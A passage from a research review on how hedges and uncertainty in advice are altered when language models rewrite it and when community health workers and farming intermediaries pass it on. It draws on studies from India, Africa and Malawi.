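Belem and colleagues gave both texts to a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, without saying which was the original, and asked which one expressed its main finding with greater certainty. The model answered on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the texts the second time, and counted the pair as a tie if the model favored a different text each time. They compared the texts directly because scoring each one separately proved unreliable. An existing classifier gave nearly all confident sentences the top score, so its scores could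 not show whether one was more confident than another.

One radiologist described a shadow on a lung as "concerning for pneumonia". A rewrite changed this to "a strong likelihood of pneumonia". The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, while an older classifier found no difference. Many readers would agree with the judge, but it isn't obvious how much certainty a radiologist means to express with "concerning for".

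To check the judge, the researchers asked people to compare 240 pairs of texts, and kept the answers of 129 participants. These participants agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts correlated with the average human opinion at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore a better guide to average opinion than a typical reader is, but some readers would miss or dispute many of the shifts it counts. The pairs came from paraphrases and news rewriting, so nobody has checked the judge in this way on text simplified for patients.

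### What simplifying does

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, each a single sentence. They had chosen half of the radiology sentences because they contained some sign of uncertainty. The models paraphrased the scientific findings or rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*, and paraphrased the radiology sentences or simplified them for a patient. These are the percentages of rewrites in which certainty changed:

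| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Every model except Gemini changed the certainty least when simplifying for patients, the task closest to relayed use. The 75% figure comes from news rewriting, where Claude and Gemini adopted the conventions of science journalism and wrote that researchers had "discovered" something. News stories written by people about the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, although those writers had other aims and more context. Style seems to matter, and asking for a village health poster might also lead a model to write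 in a confident style.

The reason medical text fared better is uncertain. Belem and colleagues suggest that training exposes a model to many general scientific claims, so it may revert to familiar, firmer phrasing, whereas training gives it no information about one patient's chest. However, they found no meaningful relationship between whether a model already treated a scientific claim as true and whether it strengthened that claim.

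Most of the models raised the certainty of text more often than they lowered it. Across the two radiology tasks, increases outnumbered decreases by 3 to 1 for GPT-5.4 nano and by between 1.5 and 1.9 to 1 for Claude, Gemini and Qwen. Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. For three of the models, rates for simplification alone can be calculated from the published figures. GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of about 8% of sentences and lowered that of about 5%. Claude raised about 12% and lowered about 8%, and Gemini raised 16% and lowered 11%. The imbalance was smaller than in paraphrasing, and a patient would quite often receive a version that was too doubtful.

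These percentages can't be compared with the 91% loss of reliability in human retelling, which measured a loss of effect on listeners. Belem and colleagues count every sentence that changed at all, so a slight change of tone counts as much as a deleted warning. A model could slightly alter a quarter of the sentences and still leave readers with almost the same beliefs as the original would.

For whole radiology reports the rates were much lower, between 2% and 5% of sentences, probably because most sentences in a report are plain observations that need no hedge. Belem and colleagues treat this as early evidence because they haven't validated the judge for longer texts. The judge also can't detect omissions that would matter to a worker, because it compares only sentences that have a counterpart in the rewrite. If a summary leaves out "take her to the clinic if she stops drinking", the missing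 caveat doesn't count as distortion.

Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty. On radiology paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 27.4% of cases, hardly better than the much smaller Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini did best, at 11.1%, ahead of the full-size GPT-5.4 at 19%. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

### Repeated rewriting and careful prompts

Before anyone reads a medical answer, one model might draft it, another check it against guidelines, and a third shorten it for WhatsApp. Belem and colleagues imitated this repeated rewriting by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. For the scientific findings, nearly all the change in how certain they sounded came with the first paraphrase. For the radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept growing, by a further 13 to 20 percentage points between the first paraphrase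 and the fifth, and with Claude Haiku it doubled from 20% to 40%. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed.

This may be partly because radiologists hedge a great deal. About five in every hundred words in the radiology text expressed uncertainty, three times as many as in the scientific findings, so each paraphrase had more of them to remove. Health advice for a sick child is probably closer to the radiology reports in how much it hedges.

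Developers who want repeatable answers often set a model to always choose the most likely next word. This setting increased distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, mostly toward greater certainty.

Instructing the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the certainty unchanged reduced distortion somewhat. The researchers tested these three instructions only on the scientific findings. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting. The instruction about certainty also brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance.

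Even though these errors cancel out on average, they still blur the difference between firm diagnoses and weak ones. Training might preserve that difference better than instructions do.

### Why one study finds inflation and another finds convergence

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, also passed text repeatedly through a model but got a different result. They wrote ten short passages with the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most tentative passage presented its claims as speculative, and the most extreme used the phrases "biological certainty" and "mathematical fact". They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash each passage and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, 100 times over. They ran 100 such chains for each passage.

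The passages began with assertiveness scores between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and all ended near 4.4. The tentative ones became firmer by up to 1.8 points, and the assertive ones became more moderate by up to 2.6. Those that started out assertive still finished slightly higher on average, at 4.54 compared with 4.29 for the tentative ones, but no reader would notice a difference that small.

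A model that pulls every text towards a moderate level of confidence can still raise confidence more often than it lowers it. If it moves each text's confidence score halfway to 4.4, three tentative texts that start at 2 rise to 3.2, and one confident text that starts at 6 falls to 5.2. This result could be called inflation, because three of the four scores rose, or convergence, because the range of scores halved.

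The mix of texts can't fully explain this, though. Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of uncertain and certain sentences, and most models still strengthened the uncertain ones more often than they weakened the certain ones. Confident sentences in real reports are probably already close to the models' default level of certainty, so a small shift towards it goes unnoticed, while hedged sentences can change more. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, the most assertive passages lost the most assertiveness, but they used phrases such as "mathematical fact", which radiologists don't write.

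The two groups also asked models for different things. Paraphrasing a sentence requires a model to keep all of its meaning, but asking for "the important parts" encourages it to leave things out. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, a 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words over 100 steps. The city's name always remained. Half of the hedges were gone after a single step, though the article contained only two, one of them a councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase".

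Ghafouri and Ferrara used chains of a hundred rewrites, far more than any health chatbot needs, and scored assertiveness only at every tenth step. They therefore couldn't measure how much certainty changes after one or two rewrites, which is the usual case. Belem and colleagues' figures are a better guide to that. The sweetener passages also covered only one topic and involved one model.

Still, the direction is worrying when a worker relays a model's message, because the wording itself drifts towards the middle, as listeners' beliefs did in the forecast experiments. The worker could then pass on the wrong degree of doubt even if she read the message aloud word for word. She might not suspect a problem, since human readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments rated text that had been through the chains as more credible and more polished than the originals, even though they recalled fewer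 facts from it.

### Translation and speech

Many workers read the answer in a language other than the one the model handles best, and translation can also change a hedge. For example, the English "may" gives permission in "she may eat before the injection" but expresses a possibility in "she may vomit afterwards", and a translation program has to distinguish the two.

Linguists call this part of meaning modality, and programmers struggled with it long before chatbots. *Use of Modality and Negation in Semantically-Informed Syntactic MT* (2015) traces work on the problem back to 1994. It describes a system that labelled signs of modality and negation in its training texts so the translation program could learn to handle them. *A Modality Lexicon and its use in Automatic Tagging* (2014) reports that one such labelling program was right 86% of the time, and that labelling improved translation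 where training texts were scarce. Such texts are still scarce for many of the languages that health workers speak, but these systems predate the language models that now do much of the translating.

*ACES* (2022) is a collection of deliberately flawed translations for testing the automatic scores that developers use to compare translation systems. In one example, a German sentence means that a new rule could end a certain freedom, but the flawed English version has "will" instead of "could". Other examples leave out the modal verb. If the flawed version scores as high as the correct one, a developer who relies on the score has no reason to reject a system that deletes hedges. But the errors in *ACES* were inserted by hand, so the collection can't show how often real systems make them.

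None of these works gives that rate for Hindi, Kinyarwanda or any other language. Belem and colleagues tested only English, and note that hedging conventions vary considerably between languages. They also mention a 2025 study by Mohamed and colleagues on chains of translations, which tracked changes in facts and meaning but not in certainty. The figures for simplified English are a poor substitute. Translation might preserve more hedges than simplification does, because a translator has to account for every word, or fewer if the model has seen little text in the language.

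The same studies did not test spoken answers. Listeners in the forecast experiments could judge some of the speakers by their manner as well as their words. If a synthetic voice reads a guess and a well-founded answer in the same tone, the listener has only the words to go on, and she can't look back at a "may" she missed. In Rajasthan, the workers who found written Hindi difficult had the most reason to choose audio, so any loss caused by speech would mostly affect them.

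## How do community health workers read and pass on what a model tells them?

A model's advice reaches a family in two steps. The worker first decides what the output means and whether to believe it, and then decides what to say. In studies of the first step, workers mostly took the output as fact. Evidence on the second step includes a few anecdotes about relayed answers and better evidence on how workers counsel families in general. None of these studies compared a model's answer with what a family then heard.

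### A prediction taken for a reading

*If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how community health workers read a model's output. The researchers asked 35 workers in rural Uttar Pradesh to photograph a yellow baby doll with a tablet app, which then reported that the "baby" had moderate or severe jaundice. To explain the prediction, the app showed pictures highlighting the parts of the body that had supposedly influenced it most. The app was a mock-up with no model behind it, and the researchers had chosen each prediction in advance. Most of the workers had never heard of AI, and 28 of the 35 had at most a high-school education.

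The workers treated the prediction like a thermometer reading. One said that "a machine can never be wrong." When an explanation contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they began to doubt their own knowledge rather than the app. Unlike a thermometer, a diagnostic model infers a disease from signs that may have other causes. It is still understandable that the workers treated the two alike, because the devices they carry give results without reasons, and those results are usually right.

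The health workers also misread the explanations as symptoms. A yellow patch on the chest was supposed to mean that the chest had influenced the prediction, but the workers thought it meant that the chest had jaundice. Although they knew that jaundice affects the whole body, they talked about one part having more jaundice than another when they looked at the picture.

Confidence figures caused more confusion. In one version, the app labelled three possible severities with 95%, 3% and 2% confidence. One worker ignored the percent sign and read 95 as a body temperature in Fahrenheit, but this reading no longer made sense when she came to 3 and 2. Another thought the numbers showed decreasing symptoms. When the researchers then made the picture of the most likely severity the largest, several workers concluded that the pictures showed children of different ages. Word labels such as "least confidence"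 did not help either, though one worker guessed correctly that they were about what people in the field should trust more.

One worker did realise that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one, which is how a worker should treat such an app. She inferred this from the translation, because the closest Hindi word for "predicted" also means "prophecy". This was only one person, but it suggests that an everyday word can sometimes convey doubt when a percentage does not.

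A chatbot's answer might be easier to interpret than these pictures. A worker who can't make sense of a colour bar may understand "I can't be sure until you count her breaths." But the workers seldom read the smaller text on the screen unless someone asked them to, so they might also miss a caveat at the end of a long answer.

Okolo and colleagues propose finding out what workers already do when a rapid diagnostic test is inconclusive. Workers might repeat the test, rely on symptoms or refer the patient, and an app could prompt them to do the same when its prediction is uncertain. They would then know how to respond without interpreting a number.

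### A friend's voice and the government's

Workers also judge an answer by who seems to be giving it. For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain showed 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan mock screenshots of four chatbots that gave the same health content and differed only in its apparent source. Asked when a baby should get the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, one chatbot said only to give it at birth, or within a year if missed. Another said that 84% of ASHAs in the area gave it at birth. The third attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow ASHA, and the fourth to Health Department guidelines.

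The workers strongly preferred the friendly chatbot that told stories about colleagues like Radhika, choosing it in 53 of its 61 comparisons with another version. They said it felt like talking to another ASHA, and that they could ask it about menstruation or their own mistakes without fear of being scolded. They found the Health Department version stiff and long-winded, and chose it in 11 comparisons.

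Each worker then read four more exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice. About half the answers were wrong. Some questions were routine, with a clear answer in the training materials. Others were harder, such as what to do when a mother wants a hospital birth but her family resists. These are the percentages of answers that workers said they would follow:

| Apparent source | Routine, correct | Routine, wrong | Harder, correct | Harder, wrong |
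|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 55.6 | 85.7 | 53.3 |
| Most ASHAs in the area | 86.7 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 80.0 |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 75.0 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 |
| Health Department | 90.5 | 9.1 | 88.9 | 7.1 |

These percentages are based on small numbers. They imply that workers accepted 34 of the 36 wrong answers presented as a colleague's story and 2 of the 25 that came from the Health Department. The difference is still much too large to be due to chance.

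Wadhwa and colleagues subtract the share of wrong answers that workers followed from the share of correct ones, and call the result "calibrated trust", though it measures discrimination rather than calibration. It was above 80 points for the official version on both kinds of question, and slightly negative for the colleague's story. If a chatbot answered 90 of 100 routine questions correctly, workers at these rates would follow about 81 correct answers and one wrong one from the official version, but about 68 correct answers and nine wrong ones from the colleague's story.

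Workers' comments help explain this. One said that when the friendly chatbot confirmed something she did every day, she gave it "just a quick yes." Another knew the right answer and caught a mistake in the official version because the formal style made her slow down and compare. A third read that a child who misses a vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard of this rule and felt confused, but the chatbot said another ASHA at her health centre had given the same advice. She decided the rule must have changed since her training.

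But tone may not be the whole explanation, because the official version's mistakes were probably also easier to catch. A false statement about Health Department guidelines contradicts what every ASHA learned in training, but a story about a colleague who stopped counselling a family could well be true. The experiment can't separate this difference from the effect of a formal style.

The researchers varied the source of the advice but not how certain it sounded, so their results don't show whether a hedge would have made workers more careful. Still, if a colleague's story can lead workers to accept nearly every wrong answer, adding "probably" to it may have little effect.

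### When the chatbot has no answer

The chatbot that Ramjee and colleagues deployed in Rajasthan combined the voices of a friend and the government. Its name on WhatsApp, ASHA Saheli, means a female friend of ASHAs, while its welcome messages mentioned a partnership with the state health ministry. One worker said she trusted it because "whatever the government says is correct." But in the mock-ups, the government's voice had made workers more careful. Perhaps a formal answer prompts a worker to check it, while an official endorsement at sign-up only reassures her about the chatbot as a whole.

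Workers also trusted the chatbot because they kept finding that it was right. They began by asking questions whose answers they knew, and sometimes checked its replies with nurse-midwives, doctors or handbooks. As its answers proved correct, they checked less and less, although the researchers had warned them in training that it could make mistakes. Before the launch, two doctors had scored samples of its answers at 94% and 85% for accuracy. But when a chatbot is usually right, workers get little practice in noticing its mistakes.

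The model's clearest signal of uncertainty was the reply "I don't know", which it gave to 264 clinical questions, about one in six. At least three nurse-midwives then had to agree on an answer, and they did so for only 19 of those questions. Their answers took about two and a half days on average, and by then the worker had usually found out some other way.

Workers' next step depended on how much the answer mattered and how much they already knew. If the question was urgent, they asked someone else or looked it up. One worried about accidentally giving infants too much iron syrup, and a health officer reassured her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. If workers knew part of the answer, they made do with that. Another worker asked three times which hospitals offered free treatment under a government scheme, got no answer, and sent people to the two hospitals she knew. Ramjee and colleagues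 don't say whether she mentioned that there might be others. If workers were just curious, they usually dropped the question.

Workers said that being told when the chatbot couldn't answer made them trust it more, because it otherwise seemed to give the right answer. This is a reasonable response to an honest source, but it overlooks answers that are only probably right. A worker who divides answers into known and unknown may not look for a hedge in an answer that seems complete.

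The chatbot's heaviest user rejected its advice to take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, because she believed they should be taken at night after food. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her, but Ramjee and colleagues judged that the chatbot was right. A long-held belief could therefore outweigh the chatbot's advice, and asking a supervisor did not always correct a mistake.

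Colleagues outside the study also asked questions through the 20 workers who had access, and one worker played a spoken answer about protecting newborns from heat to 16 or 17 other ASHAs. Any of them who later used it with a family would have been relying on her memory of hearing it once.

The best-documented case of an answer reaching end users involves the two women who feared the contraceptive injection. As the worker remembered it, the chatbot's answer was that irregular periods were "just the side effects of the injection", and that they were temporary and did not cause infertility. Her version contains no hedge, but her account alone can't show whether the chatbot gave none or she left it out.

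But workers may not use a chatbot for long. When Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan, 19 had heard of ASHA Saheli but none had used it in the past month. One said she was overwhelmed by digital reporting, and another said she couldn't afford the mobile data.

### What workers tell a hesitant caller

Sehgal and colleagues also recorded how these ASHAs counsel someone who hesitates. At the start of each session, a member of a partner charity handed the worker a phone and said that a woman wanted advice. The caller was an actor with a script. In half the calls she had a nine-month-old daughter and was wary of Antara, the contraceptive injection. In the other half she had four daughters, and her family wanted her to keep trying for a son. The researchers explained the deception afterwards and asked for consent to use the recording. No model gave advice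 in these calls, so they show how workers talk about medical matters but not how they relay AI answers.

When the caller raised a worry, the workers often avoided it in one of four ways:

- They returned to health risks. One caller repeatedly asked who would support her in old age without a son, and the worker kept answering that another pregnancy was risky.
- They denied that there was a problem.
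- They promised help without saying what it would be. Asked how to convince a husband and mother-in-law, a worker replied, "We will explain."
- They listed contraceptive methods without explaining them.

The denials matter most for how uncertainty is passed on. Irregular periods are a well-documented side effect of Antara, and some workers acknowledged them and discussed what to do about them. But when the caller mentioned what she had heard, one worker said, "No, nothing like that will happen." Even if a chatbot had told this worker that the injection sometimes causes irregular periods, the worker might still have told the caller that it never does.

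The workers also gave firm but contradictory estimates of how long a woman needs to recover from sterilisation, ranging from 8–10 days to two months. None of them said that the figure was uncertain, explained what it depended on or suggested asking a clinician. When one worker said a month, the caller asked who would do the housework and said she couldn't have the operation now. A range, with an explanation of what could shorten or lengthen recovery, would have helped her plan better.

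The workers may not have known that their estimates were uncertain, because each had perhaps heard only one figure in training. In another call, though, a worker twice said that it would do no harm to become pregnant again with a nine-month-old at home, but in her interview soon afterwards she correctly explained the risks of closely spaced pregnancies. Like the people who retold forecasts, she gave a better answer when asked directly, although surprise and nerves could also explain her mistake on the call.

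When a caller asked one worker about a contraceptive pill, the worker said she didn't have much information about it and went back to recommending condoms. She avoided guessing, but the caller didn't learn about an option that might have suited her. A worker who is unsure about a model's answer might likewise recommend only what she already knows well, without telling the family what the model advised or that she was unsure about it.

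The 20 phone calls are a weak basis for generalising, because the workers usually counsel women they know, over many visits, and several seemed to think the researchers were assessing them for the government. In interviews they described more patient approaches. One worker arranged to talk by phone with a woman who could not speak freely in front of her family.

At the end of each session, the worker practised on a chatbot that played a hesitant woman and spoke her lines aloud. Two workers suggested playing the audio to relatives who were resisting their advice. One said that with the recording she could "make them listen, make them understand". The recording contained an imaginary client's worries rather than medical advice, but workers could do the same with a chatbot that answers health questions, and playing its answer aloud would preserve every hedge. However, a worker who wants a recording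 to help win an argument, as these two did, might not play one that sounds doubtful. Sehgal and colleagues advise keeping the practice chatbot out of home visits, partly because families and workers might treat its voice as an authority.

### Persuading with health information

A larger study in the state of Bihar also found that workers use medical arguments when a family refuses. *Community health workers' counseling is based on a deficit model of behavior change* (Goldwater, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews held in 2019 with 146 ASHAs and 291 young mothers about invented cases. In one, a pregnant woman called Rekha decides not to take the iron and folic acid tablets her ASHA recommended. The interviewers asked why Rekha had refused, and then what the ASHA should have said to convince her.

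ASHAs mentioned social reasons, such as pressure from relatives, in 36% of their explanations for refusals like Rekha's, and health reasons in 59%. When suggesting how to persuade the woman, they mentioned social matters in only 10% of their answers and health in 84%. The difference was largest for a woman deciding whether to delay her first child, where social reasons appeared in 64% of the explanations and none of the suggestions.

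The researchers call this a deficit model, the assumption that people refuse because they lack information and will agree once they have it. The mothers reasoned in much the same way. Social reasons made up 21% of their explanations but 5% of their suggestions. About half of the mothers whose literacy the researchers recorded could not read. So training is probably not the only source of this way of reasoning, although Goldwater and colleagues think training may reinforce it.

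The interviewers did not ask about uncertainty, but a worker who expects medical facts to convince a family may want a model to give her a stronger argument. "These tablets keep the baby healthy" is then more useful to her than "these tablets probably help", though neither sentence helps much if the real obstacle is Rekha's husband.

### Why a worker might leave out the doubt

A worker who understands a hedge may still choose not to repeat it. Sehgal and colleagues note that ASHAs receive a payment for each sterilisation client whom they counsel, motivate and follow up. Several workers also remembered their training as advice to keep explaining until the family agreed, although the national manual also covers listening and negotiation. If a hedge makes a family more likely to refuse, the payments and the remembered advice give workers reasons to leave it out. Whether they actually do so for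 these reasons is a guess. Sehgal and colleagues did not compare topics with and without payments, and say that they can't establish why workers responded as they did.

A worker may also want to protect the family from worry. One worker who tried the jaundice app warned that "explaining too much would cause the villagers to worry or panic." She was talking about how much detail the explanations should include, and she had not yet used such an app with a real family. Her comment is still the most direct statement in these studies of a reason to withhold information.

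A health worker's concern for her own standing may also affect how she passes on a model's uncertainty. Ved and Scott (2020), in *Counseling Is a Relationship Not Just a Skill*, argue that an ASHA's influence depends on her relationships with families and on support from the health system. The workers in Uttar Pradesh hoped that an app's explanations would make people trust them more. A worker in this position may fear that "the machine isn't sure" will sound like "I don't know my job".

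The best evidence that health workers conceal doubt to protect themselves comes from the nurse-midwives in Rajasthan. They could answer the chatbot's questions with "I don't know", and the researchers had told them their answers would reach workers anonymously. Most still preferred to ignore a question they couldn't answer. One explained, "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer." She was worried about colleagues and a written record, though, so she might be more open with a patient.

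A worker might also mention doubt to protect her standing, because she will still be living in the village if the advice turns out to be wrong. The two women in Rajasthan were afraid of the injection because they had heard that other women's periods had become irregular. If a worker tells a woman that this never happens and it then does, the woman may stop believing her and tell the neighbours. A warning could make the worker look better informed when the side effect appears.

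A worker who doesn't pass on a hedge may simply have misread it, like the woman who took a confidence figure for a temperature, or forgotten it by the time she reached the house. A clearer answer might help a worker who misunderstood, and a reminder might help one who forgot, but neither will do much for a worker who thinks that mentioning the doubt would be unkind or would cost her a payment.

### Trials in Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya

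Larger studies of language models in Africa have not examined what workers pass on either.

In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues had models and local clinicians answer community health workers' questions. They had trained the workers to describe the patient's age, symptoms and history, and nurses removed 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings because of poor audio or missing information, so the models received fuller questions than the ASHAs' chatbot often did. Local clinicians scored lowest on family planning, where doctors averaged 3.42 out of 5 and nurses 3.24, while the best model averaged at least 4.3 on every topic. A model could therefore be especially useful for family planning, on which the ASHAs' own advice was so inconsistent, provided that workers passed its answers on accurately.

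*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers in Nigeria who received a model's advice about real patients. The 21 participants were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and much more training than an ASHA. Over 660 visits at two clinics in the city of Kano, each worker examined a patient and wrote a care plan, then could revise it after a language model commented on it. A doctor separately examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the worker's two plans. The analysis of these comparisons covers only 491 visits, because a software error in earlier visits had always shown doctors the unassisted plan first.

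The workers liked the advice and acted on it, changing their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's advice, workers ordered fewer tests that would have come back negative for malaria, but more for anaemia and urinary infections.

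The workers' choices among the model's suggestions help explain why the plans didn't improve. The model made nearly four suggestions per patient, and those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Workers followed around a third of the suggestions, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought the plan closer to the doctor's. The researchers had trained them to expect that the advice might be flawed and to accept only what they agreed with. If workers with three years of training can't easily pick out the better suggestions, a general warning that the model makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough for an ASHA.

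The visits took place in early 2025, and current models would probably give better advice, but that wouldn't by itself make workers better at recognising the bad suggestions that remain. Abaluck and colleagues also couldn't learn how workers pass on a model's advice, because for ethical reasons they had told workers not to comment to patients on their health.

A smaller Nigerian study, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025), had 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers answer health questions with and without ChatGPT, then had both clinicians and patients rate the answers. Answers written with ChatGPT's help scored higher for accuracy, completeness, empathy and trustworthiness. But a patient can trust an answer more because it sounds surer, so the trust ratings don't show whether patients understood what was uncertain.

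In the largest of these studies, Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that checked clinicians' decisions at 15 primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. They compared nearly 40,000 visits, some with the model and some without. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the model's help. These were trained clinicians who treated patients themselves, so the study did not test how community health workers relay a model's advice. Abaluck and colleagues point out that reviewers who see only the records can't account for anything the clinician overlooked or chose not to write down. Reviewers also can't assess what the clinician told the patient but didn't record, including how sure the diagnosis was.

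## What happens to advice and forecasts on the way to farmers?

Farming advice often passes through more people than health advice does, and researchers in Malawi have measured how much the people at each step know. Extension agents there correctly answered just over four of six questions about a planting method, and farmers just under four, so most of the loss happened before the advice reached farmers. Seasonal forecasts are harder to pass on because they are probabilities, and national weather agencies often remove the probabilities before the forecasts reach a village. In 2025 India sent monsoon forecasts directly to the phones of 38 million farmers, largely bypassing intermediaries.

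### How far apart should the pits be?

Pit planting means sowing a crop, usually maize, in small hand-dug pits. It can raise yields and help crops cope with extreme weather, but only if the farmer gets several details right. To find out where those details get lost, Niu and Ragasa asked extension agents, lead farmers and other farmers in Malawi the same questions in *Selective attention and information loss in the lab-to-farm knowledge chain* (2018). The questions covered how wide and deep the pits should be, how far apart to dig them, how to arrange them, whether to use fertilizer and what kind. They counted an answer as right if it matched what agronomic research recommends. An earlier version, *Limited Attention and Information Loss in the Lab-to-Farm Knowledge Chain* (2017), gives the answers in detail.

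| Group | Correct answers out of 6 | Typical (median) spacing between pits |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6, by definition | 50–100 cm recommended |
| Extension agents | 4.35 | 70 cm |
| Lead farmers | 3.79 | 60 cm |
| Other farmers | 3.69 | 35 cm |

On average, agents missed 1.65 of the six details, lead farmers missed 0.56 more than agents, and ordinary farmers missed about 2.3 in total. The difference between lead farmers and ordinary farmers is small enough that it could be due to chance. Lead farmers may have taught their neighbours nearly everything they knew, or both groups may have learned the method elsewhere. The second explanation is plausible because Ragasa, in a conference version of the paper, cites national surveys in which only 1% to 3% of households reported getting advice from a lead farmer.

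Nineteen of the other farmers had learned about the pits directly from an agent. They scored about 4.5 on average, compared with 3.6 for the rest. The gap raises doubts about how much lead farmers pass on, although 19 is a small group and agents may seek out keener farmers.

Farmers knew some details much better than others. Among those who had heard of pit planting, including lead farmers, 85% knew to use fertilizer and 94% named a suitable kind, but only 38% gave an acceptable spacing and 22% an acceptable depth. A farmer can guess that fertilizer helps, but has to remember a number for the spacing. The typical answer for spacing got smaller each time the advice was passed on, until it was too small. It shrank even between lead farmers and their neighbours, whose total scores were almost the same.

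The main text of the 2017 version recommends pits 5–15 cm deep and 15–50 cm wide, but its appendix swaps the two ranges. The percentages fit the main text. The typical agent answered 30 cm for both depth and width, and so would have lost a point whichever version is right. Part of the apparent loss between researchers and agents may therefore be disagreement about the right pit size. The mix-up might also explain why Ragasa lists diameter, rather than depth, among the details that people most often ignored.

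All six questions tested whether farmers knew the content of the advice. Nobody asked them how sure they were or whether an agent had described any of it as doubtful, so the scores don't show what farmers knew about its reliability. The scores also don't track a single message, whereas the forecast experiments did, because Niu and Ragasa matched agents to farmers by area and not by who had taught whom. The scores exclude the roughly three-quarters of Malawi's farmers who had never heard of pit planting.

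The researchers explain the missing details with a theory of selective attention. Noticing takes effort, so people attend only to what they think matters. A farmer who assumes that spacing is unimportant will not notice it at a demonstration or in her own field, so she may never learn otherwise, even after years of experience. The theory could also apply to caveats, if a lead farmer thinks experts add them out of politeness. Niu and Ragasa suggest a one-page handout or short video with a checklist of the important details. They did not test this, but it resembles the reminders that helped people pass on reliability in the forecast experiments.

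### Teaching takes effort

The people who retold economic forecasts had signed up to do so. A farmer who teaches her neighbours gives up time she could spend on her own plot, and she may get nothing in return. In *Social Learning and Communication*, BenYishay and Mobarak (2014) studied the effect of rewarding such farmers in an experiment across 168 Malawian villages. Malawi needed farmers to teach because about half of its extension agent posts were vacant, and each agent in the sample was responsible for an average of 2,450 households.

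In some villages, the agent promoted pit planting or a composting method himself. In others, he trained either one lead farmer, who usually had more land and schooling than the neighbours, or five "peer farmers", whom the village had picked as typical. The researchers randomly chose some of these teachers and offered them a small reward, such as a bag of seed, if their neighbours learned the method in the first year and used it in the second. For comparison, they also tested untrained farmers whom villages had picked in the same way.

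Peer farmers without a reward knew little more about the method than the untrained comparison farmers. Those with a reward scored about twice as high as the comparison farmers, and 75% of households reported that these peer farmers had held a training session or demonstration. Neighbours' test scores averaged 9% in villages with no programme. They were 3 percentage points higher where peer farmers taught without a reward, which could be due to chance, and 12 points higher where peer farmers were rewarded. After two years, 1% of households in villages with no programme used pit planting. The share was about 10 percentage points higher in villages with rewarded peer farmers.

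Not every result fits this pattern. Where agents did the teaching, neighbours learned more in the first year when the agent had no reward, which BenYishay and Mobarak call surprising. This extra learning generally did not carry over into what farmers did in the second year.

Some of a message may therefore be lost in a chain because people had no reason to learn it properly, and a clearer model answer would do little for them. But a reward also affects what people choose to say. If a peer farmer gets seed when her neighbours adopt a method, she could lose the seed by mentioning that the method sometimes fails, much as an ASHA could lose a payment by mentioning doubt. Even so, neighbours rated rewarded peer farmers as more honest and knowledgeable. Rewarding peer farmers for what their neighbours know might be safer, because a test of that knowledge can include questions about when the method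 doesn't work.

### "Normal to above-normal"

Uncertainty is the main content of a seasonal forecast, whereas it is an addition to an agent's lesson on pit planting. The usual format is the tercile forecast. *Flexible forecast presentation overcomes longstanding obstacles to using probabilistic seasonal forecasts* (Hansen and colleagues, 2022) traces this format to regional meetings of meteorologists that began in southern Africa in 1996.

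To make a seasonal rainfall forecast, forecasters rank past seasons from driest to wettest and divide them into three equal groups, or terciles: below normal, normal and above normal. With 30 past seasons, each group has ten. If forecasters knew nothing about the coming season, they would give each group a one-in-three chance. The forecast shifts those chances, for example to 20% below normal, 40% normal and 40% above normal.

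In many countries, this becomes a statement about the most likely one or two groups before it reaches rural people or the general public. These three invented forecasts would all become the same message:

| Chance of below-normal rain | Chance of normal rain | Chance of above-normal rain | What the village hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 34% | 34% | "Normal to above-normal" |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | "Normal to above-normal" |
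| 5% | 35% | 60% | "Normal to above-normal" |

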